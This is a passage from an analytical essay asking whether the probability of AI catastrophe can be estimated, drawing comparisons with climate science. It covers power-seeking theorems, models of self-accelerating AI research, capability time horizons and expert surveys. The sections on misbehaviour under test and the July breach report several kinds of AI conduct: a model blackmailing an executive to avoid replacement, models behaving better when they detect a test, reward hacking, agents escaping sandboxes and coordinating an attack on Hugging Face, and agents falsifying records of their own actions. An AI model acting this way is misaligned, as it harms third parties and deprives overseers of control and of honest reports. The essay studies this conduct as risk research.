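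Thorstad supports his view with a small test. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understands the objection. It is weak evidence about what a much more capable system would do during a long task with nobody watching, because a system, like a person, can understand a rule and still break it.

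### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to derive this missing relation mathematically, starting from instrumental convergence. This is the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same things, such as resources and survival, because these help with almost any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) presented the first formal theory of this tendency.

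They used Markov decision processes, which are simple mathematical worlds. Such a world has a fixed list of states, and in each state the agent chooses an action that leads to another state, perhaps with some randomness. Each state carries a reward, and the agent always follows a plan that earns as much as possible. They defined the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to earn future reward from it:

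POWER(s) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × E[V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward the agent can earn starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values later rewards. E is the average over many possible sets of rewards. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a permanently shut-down agent has a power of 1/2, because it stays in one state forever and that state's reward is 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such rewards. With n such states to choose from, its power is n / (n + 1).

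Turner and colleagues' main results concern which futures "most" sets of rewards favour. Suppose an agent can end up permanently in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, and cares only about its long-run average reward. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the states in 24 ways. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of these arrangements, so the agent avoids it in the other 18. More generally, they proved that when one set of available futures contains a relabelled copy of another, then under certain conditions at least as many arrangements favour the larger set. Shutdown leaves only one future, so most arrangements favour avoiding it.

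The proof shows that, in these worlds, an AI's tendency to resist being switched off comes from how the options are arranged and needs no human-like instinct. This answers critics who say that anyone who expects such resistance must be confusing machines with people. But the result holds for a finite world and an agent that plans perfectly. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks hide part of the world from the agent, and that trained systems are rarely optimal. They only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at others' expense, and they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power in their sense leads an agent to disempower others.

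In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped the assumption of perfect planning and showed that similar tendencies appear in many decision procedures that can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing their goal. Turner later argued on his website, TurnTrout, that optimal policies were a misleading way to think about alignment and that the newer paper had a better chance of applying to realistic systems, though he remained proud of the original.

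### Counting goals

The theorems give every arrangement of rewards equal weight, but developers don't choose an AI's rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward and that some arrangements are more likely than others. Thorstad illustrates the problem with a choice between helping an old woman across the road and robbing her. He could also blackmail or murder her, and each extra crime adds to the number of arrangements that favour a crime. The extra options don't make him more likely to commit one, because his values came from his upbringing rather than a random draw.

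His other example is a world with a "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most arrangements favour going there, so developers could keep dangerous agents busy by telling them about it. One could reply that a sensible agent would treat all those states as nearly the same, but that means giving up on predicting behaviour by counting states.

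Sherwood's team had a milder form of this problem. Their choice of prior affected the result, but three lines of evidence limited how much. The theorems use no data that could outweigh the initial choice, so dividing the world into states differently can reverse the conclusion.

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a perfectly rational superintelligence has random desires, and asks which acts it is more likely to choose than chance would suggest. He finds much less convergence than Nick Bostrom, who gave the thesis its best-known form, had proposed. There is a bias towards acts that leave less to luck, preserve the superintelligence's present desires, and give it more choices later, but no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources. Gallow adds that a thing can be useful without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would be useful to him, but he isn't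 going to spend his life trying to earn it. Similarly, a machine that only wants to fetch someone milk quickly would waste time by first acquiring a supercomputer.

Critics dispute even the parts that Gallow accepts. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Nate Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the whole thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

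These objections show that the theorems can't supply the probability in Carlsmith's argument, because estimating it requires knowing which goals training produces, and the theorems don't cover that. The objections don't show that AI systems will be safe, and Gallow concludes that the dangers call for careful empirical work.

### AI research that speeds itself up

Economists have developed a more measurable theory of a different part of the problem, the speed at which AI improves. If AI systems help discover better training methods, those methods produce better systems, which then help with the next round of research. Cunningham, of the AI testing organisation METR, and colleagues derive the condition under which this loop speeds up without additional researchers or chips. The condition can hold for a time and then fail, so meeting it once would not mean that progress keeps speeding up forever.

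Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can reach the same ability with half the compute. A's percentage growth speeds up by itself if a 1 per cent rise in A increases the yearly improvement in A by more than 1 per cent. That happens when:

s + q × u × c > 1

Here s is the direct effect of past discoveries on the next ones. It is below 1 in most industries because good ideas get harder to find. The effect of more research effort is q, u is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the capabilities index, and c is the number of points gained per unit of the logarithm of A. If s is below 1, writing r for q / (1 − s) turns the condition into:

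r × u × c > 1

The letter r is the overall return to research: how many times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort. Both seemed to triple each year, so r is about 1. For c they use 6.5, assuming that better algorithms raise ability just as extra compute does. They have almost no evidence for u, so they calculate the value it would need:

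u > 1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

For the loop to sustain itself, one more point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with the record of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic staff later reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the reported gain is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but is getting stronger.

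This conclusion depends heavily on r. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve. The table shows the result of putting each estimate into their condition and leaving everything else unchanged.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | r | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | First stage of training, small models | 0.4 | 42% |
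| 2.5 times | First stage, largest models | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | First stage (the figure they use) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All stages | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | All stages | 2.1 | 7% |

At the highest estimate, even the present 9 per cent would be enough for acceleration. The comparison is crude, because the estimates cover different stages of training and research effort may have grown at different rates in each. Still, changing one disputed input is enough to reverse the answer on whether progress accelerates.

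Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a second way to estimate u, which gives a more cautious result. If AI adds to research only through the systems that companies pay to run, u equals the share of research spending that goes on running them, multiplied by a factor the researchers put at 0.15 to 0.3. To reach 15 per cent, companies would have to spend about half their research budgets on running AI at the upper value, and even the entire budget would not quite be enough at the lower one. The factor comes from old studies of different tasks, and companies don't publish the share they spend on running AI.

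### The dispute over full automation

The condition becomes simpler if AI does all the thinking in AI research and doubling algorithmic efficiency is then equivalent to doubling the research effort. In that case u × c equals 1, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that this could well happen. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate r at 1, which would be exactly at the threshold.

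Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, collected estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, which range from below 1 to above it. They think the data can't settle whether r is above 1, because researchers have only very imperfect measures of the effort that goes into AI research and the progress it produces.

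Much of the argument is about compute, because researchers need it to test their ideas. A million automated scientists would achieve little if they were all waiting for the same chips. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient, so each chip could test more ideas. That has been true so far, but it may have depended on growing compute. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that recent advances help large models more than small ones. In an extreme case where better algorithms are useful only up to the level of compute available, AI ability stops rising soon after compute does, no matter how good the research is.

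Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of progress will be compressed into less than one, and a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years will be. Their simulation, in Forethought's full report, starts after AI has automated AI research and holds compute constant. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study from August 2025 in which experts gave a 20 per cent chance, and skilled general forecasters 8 per cent, that the growth of effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. These figures don't conflict, because the METR participants also had to judge whether and when automation would happen. An estimate that assumes automation is easier to argue about because it leaves out that judgement.

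### A loop with unmeasured parts

Roe and Baker's formula, ΔT = 1.2 / (1 − f), describes a similar loop, and it too has a threshold: warming would run away if f reached 1. Scientists can say with some confidence that the climate's f is about 0.6 because they measure the parts of the loop separately, using satellites for water vapour, clouds and snow. They express every part in watts per square metre per degree and add them, so an error in the small snow feedback causes only a small error in the total. In the research loop, r, u and c are multiplied, so if each could be wrong by a factor of two, the product could be wrong by a factor of eight.

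The research loop may also change as it runs. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a training process with two necessary steps, only one of which AI can improve. Progress accelerates until the other step uses nearly all the compute, and then progress slows. Climate feedbacks also change over time, as the pattern effect shows, but much less.

Companies could measure most of the missing parts if they chose to, whereas nobody could simply release the cloud data that Charney's group needed. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how much compute they use for training, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems, and how many advances their systems produce. Companies could also randomly assign extra staff to some teams and extra compute to others, or ask managers how much faster their work would go with twice the staff or compute.

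### How much of a theory this is

Climate theory also began with poor data and large omissions. Arrhenius used moonlight readings and held clouds fixed, and Manabe and Wetherald's first estimate came from a model of a single column of air. By that standard, AI theory has made a respectable start. Scaling laws have held across huge increases in compute, and the theorems identify a mechanism that doesn't depend on human-like motives. Researchers know which numbers to look for from the condition for self-sustaining growth, which has also produced a claim about the present that new data could overturn. Most arguments about AI risk lack such a claim.

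This makes a fair case for an early theory of how fast AI improves. The case for an early theory of catastrophe is much weaker, because the result of one calculation can't be used in the next. In 1979 scientists could calculate the forcing from carbon dioxide, in watts per square metre, and then use it to calculate the warming in degrees. Hoffmann's formula gives a prediction error, which is not an input to any of the power-seeking theorems. The theorems count arrangements of rewards, and nobody can convert that count into the behaviour of a trained model. The models of research give a speed of progress. Faster progress would leave less time for safeguards, but the models contain no term for whether the safeguards work.

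Arrhenius's calculation was flawed, but it gave an answer in degrees, so later scientists could replace his absorption data, add convection and see how the answer changed. To do the same for AI, researchers would first need a relation between how developers train a system and how often it seeks power. That relation would have to hold for systems more capable than the ones they used to find it.

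## What observational record exists for AI catastrophe

In climate science, the temperature record did more than any other evidence to rule out low sensitivities. A good record can make up for part of what a theory lacks. AI researchers keep records of what AI systems can do, how they misbehave, and what harm they have caused.

Thermometer readings suited climate science because they go back to the nineteenth century and a degree meant the same in 1880 as it does now. Scientists could also use an equation based on the energy budget to estimate sensitivity from measured warming.

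### Time horizons

The best-known record of AI capability is METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. For each model it fits a curve of this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b measures how sharply the model's success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR also publishes an 80 per cent horizon, which is always shorter than h and would be a quarter of it if b were 1.

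Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these 50 per cent horizons:

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

That is a 1,440-fold increase, or between ten and eleven doublings, in under four years. The 2025 paper found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, and more recent versions of the chart show one about every four months. The record is short, but the trend is far larger than the noise, and Callendar could not have claimed that about his temperature data in 1938.

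Epoch's index has also risen steadily. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report from iXBT, says that Epoch puts the gain at 14 points a year since late 2024 and that OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months, close to METR's figure. This confirms METR's figure only weakly, because the rule comes from models that METR had already measured.

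### A ruler that needs replacing

A doubling of the time horizon does not always represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For the models, tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the rise in time horizon between GPT-4 and o1 probably comes from how little difficulty increases between 2 and 30 minutes.

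METR's time-horizon scale is least reliable at the top. In January 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only five of the 31 had a measured human time, and METR estimated the rest. Five weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the test nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of it. The 95 per cent interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. On its chart page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

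The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. A systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for noise in the human times might cut the best models' 50 per cent horizons by about 30 per cent, but could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 per cent. Similarly, climate scientists know how much the planet has warmed better than they know its absolute temperature. But METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the trend,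 and ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that AI models soon master each new test, and that scores on its harder replacement are not comparable with the old ones. METR got around this by putting three sets of tasks on one scale, the time they take humans to complete. AI researchers can also run an old model on new tasks, whereas climate scientists cannot remeasure the air temperature of 1880 with a better thermometer.

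METR updated its test tasks again in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes the additions as much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of the designs useful, although the best recent models came closer than those of a year earlier. Between updates, METR sometimes relies on much less testing. For its September summary of tests on Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026), it used five tasks over ten working days.

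### Benchmarks and real work

Even a perfectly measured time horizon for software tasks would not apply to other kinds of work. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks, and estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Naam finds a large gap within software too. From company data on what employees ask AI agents to do, he calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer. Some of the gap comes from how human time is defined, because METR measures how long generally skilled programmers take, and an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. Dividing the benchmark estimates by ten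 would still leave them three to four times longer.

The company data also have problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. OpenAI warns that its employees may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. The figures would understate progress if employees handed over harder tasks, and overstate it if they learned which tasks suit the agents.

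Outsiders also cannot check some of the most important evidence. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. In November they estimated that its models' scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR attributed most of this acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI itself. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it.

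Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data because, it said, competitors could use them. It also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who says some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but who wants far more and better evidence. Nicholas Lewis could rework the Sherwood team's whole calculation because he had their inputs, but without the redacted data, nobody outside Anthropic can do the same here.

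### What a time horizon implies about danger

Even if METR could perfectly measure a new model's time horizon at 100 hours, a forecaster would still need an equation to convert that figure into a probability of catastrophe, and nobody has one. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will cause an existential disaster.

He overstates this slightly, because a short horizon would be reassuring. A system that usually fails at an hour's work is unlikely to carry out a plan that takes months. A long horizon is less informative, since it measures what a system can do but not what it would try to do.

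Even the reassurance holds only if the system works alone. Witkin points out that none of METR's original tasks involved other AI agents, but in July 2026 hundreds of agents together achieved things that none could have achieved separately.

### Misbehaviour under test

Researchers test for misbehaviour by putting a model in an invented situation many times and counting how often it misbehaves. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere gave models control of a simulated company's email. The emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. The researchers had deliberately left it few other ways to prevent the replacement, so the figure does not measure how often it would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

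In another version of the test, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 per cent of runs when it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent when it wrote that it was being tested. If models behave better when they recognise a test, and get better at recognising tests, researchers could record a fall in misbehaviour that did not happen outside the tests. Temperature records do not have this problem, because the temperature of the air does not depend on whether a thermometer is there.

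*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen and colleagues at the testing company Apollo Research and at OpenAI, reports that training cut the rate at which OpenAI's o3 secretly broke rules from 13 to 0.4 per cent. The training also made the model more likely to mention that it might be in a test. The researchers found that this awareness reduced the rule-breaking, so they could not credit the whole fall to better behaviour.

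The rate of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, also depends heavily on the task. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR found that o3 did this in 30 per cent of runs on one set of tasks and in under 1 per cent on another. The model could see the scoring code in the first set, which probably explains much of the difference. These tests establish that a kind of behaviour happens, but researchers have no standard scenario to repeat every year, as weather stations repeat the same measurement.

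### The July breach

The strongest evidence from outside such scenarios comes from an accident during a test of hacking ability that OpenAI started on 8 July 2026. The test used tens of thousands of AI agents, which OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given them began looking for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

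The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. Many also looked for ways to falsify records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated.

The 700 agents were 58 per cent of the 1,200 on the board, and at most 3.5 per cent of all the agents that OpenAI launched, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. Neither figure gives the chance that an agent will attack somebody in a different setting. The 700 decisions were also not independent, because the agents recruited and directed one another, so the breach is statistically closer to one observation than to 700.

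The investigation was unusually open but limited. METR and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They relied on AI agents, which they considered often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. Some of the activity was missing from their data. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, although according to METR's summary it removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes.

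Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of AI companies, attribute the year's hacking incidents to poor security. In Gebru and Bender (2026), *主張：「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, an essay in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, they argue that talk of "runaway models" shifts the blame from companies to their products. OpenAI was certainly responsible for agents that it had launched and failed to isolate. But poor security only explains how the agents could get out, not why hundreds of them did, and a forecaster needs to know both.

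There were other cases besides the breach. The Decoder, a news site, reported that Anthropic had disclosed incidents in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat, and that METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such events systematically and investigate the most serious ones. Until they do, the number of known cases will depend partly on who chooses to look for them and publish the results.

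### Counting harm

The AI Incident Database, which is public and began in 2020, collects reports of harm and near-harm involving AI, mostly from the press. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 of its incidents for 2024, 56 per cent more than in 2023. AI may have become more dangerous, people may have used it more, or journalists may have paid it more attention. Nobody knows how often people used AI in those years, so nobody can turn the count into a rate.

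A database built from public reports also misses what happens inside companies, along with harm whose victims never learn that AI was involved. It can count a fatal crash and an offensive image as one incident each.

Better counting would fix some of this, but researchers would still be unable to estimate the risk of catastrophe from the number of small harms. Seismologists can estimate how often large earthquakes will strike from the number of small ones, because the two follow a regular relation across many regions. AI researchers have no such relation. Most recorded harms come from errors or from people misusing AI, whereas the catastrophe that many researchers fear would come from capable systems pursuing their own goals. The number of faulty facial recognition matches, for example, might be no help in estimating the risk of such a catastrophe.

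### Three substitutes for the distant past

Climate scientists could also study the ice age, when the same planet responded to a large forcing. AI has no comparable record, so people reason from other cases that seem similar.

Earlier technologies are the most reassuring comparison, because people have feared many inventions and none has wiped out humanity. How reassuring this is depends on how many inventions are comparable to AI. If ten technologies each had the same independent chance p of causing extinction, the chance that none did would be (1 − p)^10. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 26 per cent, so surviving ten technologies cannot exclude a risk of one in four. Surviving a thousand would lower the limit to 0.3 per cent, but reaching that number would mean counting inventions like the bicycle and the zip as evidence about AI. The technologies most capable of ending civilisation,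 nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, are few and recent. They also lack the ability to make plans, which is the property of advanced AI that worries people most.

Those who are more worried often point to species that humans displaced. Many large animals died out after humans reached Australia and the Americas, and the Neanderthals disappeared after modern humans spread across Europe. Those humans probably did not want to exterminate anything, so the comparison counters the objection that a machine would need to hate people to destroy them.

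The comparison with humans' effect on other animals is weak because developers can design an AI, choose what it learns and test it before release, while the animals had no such control over humans. Living things also inherit drives to feed and multiply, which developers need not build into a machine. Intelligence does not usually decide such contests either. Rats have wiped out island birds without outwitting them, and dogs have thrived alongside a more intelligent species. Someone could get almost any probability of catastrophe from these examples by choosing which encounters to include.

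Evolution is an analogy for training rather than for the arrival of AI. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, but it produced people who want sex and sweet food and who use contraception. Humans are therefore a real case of a general intelligence whose goals differ from what it was selected for. Hubinger and colleagues use this example in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) to explain how a training process could select for one goal and produce a system that pursues another.

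Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that evolution is a poor match for AI training. Evolution shaped the genome, which sets up a brain that then does most of its learning within a lifetime, whereas developers adjust the trained network directly. He considers a person's own learning a closer comparison, and people often do come to value what their upbringing rewarded. Developers can also examine a system and retrain it, which evolution could not do. The analogy still shows that what a process selects for can differ from what the resulting minds value, but it rests on one species with human-level intelligence, so it cannot be used to estimate how often this happens.

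The ice age was also an imperfect analogue for future warming, but Cooper's team could estimate the distortion and correct for it. The fate of the Neanderthals is an imperfect analogue for AI catastrophe because humans write the data that AI systems learn from, and Neanderthals did not shape modern humans in this way. Nobody can calculate how much that difference should change an estimate of AI risk.

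### Why nobody can have seen an extinction

Geologists can study the ice age because people lived through it. No human can have a record of human extinction, whatever its probability.

In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom worked out how this distorts the record of dangers such as asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions. ("Anthropic" here refers to the position of human observers. The company has nothing to do with it.) Let P be the chance that a disaster of some kind happened in a given period, and Q the chance that it would have left nobody to study it. The chance that people who exist today will find such a disaster in their past is:

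P × (1 − Q) / (1 − P × Q)

If P is 50 per cent and Q is 90 per cent, this comes to 9 per cent. Survivors who estimated the frequency of disasters from their own history alone would underestimate it by a factor of more than five. When Q is 100 per cent, the result is zero for every P below 100 per cent, so survivors would find no disasters in their record however dangerous their world had been.

Philosophers disagree about whether a clean record is then worthless, because they disagree about when people may count their own existence as evidence. Suppose the disaster is always fatal, and compare a world where P is 10 per cent with one where it is 50 per cent. The chance of a clean history with people in it was 90 per cent in the safer world and 50 per cent in the other, so finding one favours the safer world by 1.8 to 1. But someone who takes the existence of observers as given must expect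 a clean history in both worlds, and learns nothing from it.

The disagreement over whether survival counts as evidence matters less for AI than for asteroids. If it does count, humanity's long past puts a tight limit on natural risks. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), note that humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If the risk of extinction were one in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be less than one in a million. But advanced AI was absent for nearly all of those years, so this limit doesn't apply to the risk from AI.

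### What near-misses can bound

People survive near-misses and can study them, so they offer a way around the missing record. Aviation engineers learn from flights on which one part failed and another prevented a crash. They can estimate the risk of a crash by multiplying two numbers:

rate of crashes = rate of partial failures × chance that a partial failure becomes a crash

If companies logged breaches as METR asks, researchers could measure how often AI agents leave their test environments and whether this becomes more common as agents grow more capable. The July breach already shows that current systems can coordinate against instructions.

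The obstacle is estimating what share of serious breaches would lead to a catastrophe. With five serious breaches a year, the annual risk would be about 5 per cent if that share were one in a hundred, but about one in 200,000 if it were one in a million. Engineers know which safeguards can keep an engine failure from causing a crash, and how often each one fails. Nobody has a similar list of what would keep an attack on Hugging Face from leading to the end of human control, and a more capable system might get past several safeguards at once.

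The absence of catastrophe puts only a loose upper limit on the risk. If a billion tasks had passed without a catastrophe, the tasks were independent, and future systems resembled present ones, the risk per task would be below about three in a billion, with 95 per cent confidence. At that limit, running ten billion tasks the following year would still cause about 30 catastrophes on average.

Near-misses also change the risk they reveal, because developers respond to them. OpenAI reports that its documented research effort on safety and alignment grew by 77 per cent between January and September 2026, and that growth sped up significantly after its response to the Hugging Face breach.

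## Whether estimates of AI risk constrain one another independently

Researchers have no law from which to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe and no record of past ones to extrapolate from, so they mostly ask people to estimate it. They have asked published machine-learning researchers, skilled forecasters and safety specialists, and more recently they have also asked AI models. Thousands of answers are better evidence than a handful only if the same mistake could not lie behind several of them. Sherwood's team applied this test to evidence from the ice age and the temperature record.

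### Asking AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In October 2023 it received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences, about 15 per cent of those it invited. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) describes three versions of a question about extinction, each given to different respondents. The first asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large probabilities.

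The second version asked only about a catastrophe caused by humans' inability to control AI. Any such catastrophe would also count under the first version, so its probability can't be higher than the first version's. Yet the people who were asked the second version gave a median of 10 per cent, twice the median for the first.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues, and 2,052 (10 per cent) replied. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question was now 10 per cent, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across all three versions, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per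 cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports that the 25th percentile was 1 per cent.

Opinion changed less than the doubling of the median suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small change can move the median from 5 to 10 per cent. The mean rose by only about two points.

Wording had a larger effect on another question in the same survey. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not give the same chance that every occupation could be fully automated until 2098. Differences in the definitions may explain part of the 56-year gap, but a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job.

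The low response rate is a further problem. If the nine in ten who didn't reply could hold any view, the true share of invited researchers who would give at least 10 per cent could be anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent. That is the worst case. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods compares respondents with non-respondents, which can reveal differences in seniority or field but not whether worried people were more willing to reply. The bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less.

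Asking a different group can change the answer much more than rewording the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people arriving at a Harvard event on the subject gave a median answer of between 40 and 60 per cent to a similar question. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from groups concerned with existential risk gave a median of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Both groups had chosen to spend time on the subject, many of them presumably because they already thought the risk was high.

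### Forecasters who argued for months

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to get more considered forecasts than first impressions. In it, 80 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 89 specialists made forecasts, explained their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* gives their median probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100 as 0.4 per cent for superforecasters and 3 per cent for specialists. For extinction from any cause, superforecasters gave 1 per cent and specialists 6 per cent, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

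In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 participants, half of them concerned about AI and half sceptical. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group gave a median probability of 20 per cent for an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 per cent. After weeks of reading and discussion, neither group had moved much towards the other.

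The sceptics and the concerned agreed far more about the distant future. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being over the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the concerned put it at 40 per cent. This outcome is broader than existential catastrophe, so the two pairs of figures aren't directly comparable. Still, much of the dispute seems to be about how soon the danger will arrive and whether people will have time to deal with it.

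The Forecasting Research Institute asked its current expert panel about catastrophe between 19 May and 10 June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as an event in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. The experts' median probability that AI would cause such an event by 2100 was 2 per cent if AI progress up to 2030 was slow and 10 per cent if it was rapid. Without either assumption, it was 5 per cent, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

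| Study | Who answered | Event caused by AI | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
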